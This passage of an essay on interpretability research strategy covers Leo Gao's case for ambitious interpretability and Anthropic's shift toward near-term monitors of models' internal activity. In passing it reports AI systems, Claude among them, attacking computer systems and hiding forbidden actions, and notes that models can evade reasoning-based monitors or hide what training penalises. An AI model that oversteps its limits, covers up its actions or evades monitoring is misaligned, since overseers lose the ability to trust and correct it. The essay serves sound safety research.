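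Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also worked on the reward-model experiments, defended the ambitious version in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that the better people understand why an alignment method works, the more likely it is to keep working, or at least the more likely they are to see a failure coming. People who fix software by changing settings until it runs don't know what will break it again. He thinks many practical approaches "will definitely break at some point" and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

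Gao's argument implies that ambitious research is useful even if it never produces a complete safety method. Partial understanding could show where a limited method's ceiling is, which would reduce f. One commenter expected interpretability used for practical purposes to have a low "ceiling of usefulness", because training a model against a signal encourages it to hide whatever produces the signal. Developers who understand the cause of a problem might be able to correct it without that side effect.

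Interpretability research has made real progress, though on small models. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's components, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team does this by training new models that are easier to understand, and he suggests an interpretable version of GPT-1, a very early language model, as a possible next achievement. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding that researchers have devised.

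Another commenter questioned whether full understanding is possible, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no human could hold all of it in mind. If "full understanding" means only a better explanation than other methods provide, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious version and the practical one. The commenter still wanted some ambitious research to be done, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

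### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic described a similar change a year after Google DeepMind's announcement. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

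One reason for the change is that developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and this method may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that examine a model's internal activity.

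The team also has to investigate real incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Interpretability can help investigators find out what a model was "thinking" at the time.

Lindsey says that tools for translating internal activity into text are proving practical and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic is thus preparing one limited method as another weakens, which is reasonable if the new one has a higher ceiling and is ready in time. If AI progress continues at the latest rate measured by METR, research that takes the longest time in the team's range will have to work on far more capable models than those available when it began.

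Both companies had good reasons to change direction, but their choices affect each other. Nanda and colleagues addressed only where the next researcher should work, and the answer can change as more people follow their advice. In 2025, Gao could still cite Anthropic's circuit tracing as one of the ambitious approaches. Now that Anthropic's team is focused on nearer-term work, an additional researcher pursuing an ambitious approach might contribute more than they would have a year ago, unless the difficulties that led both teams to change direction have also made success much less likely.
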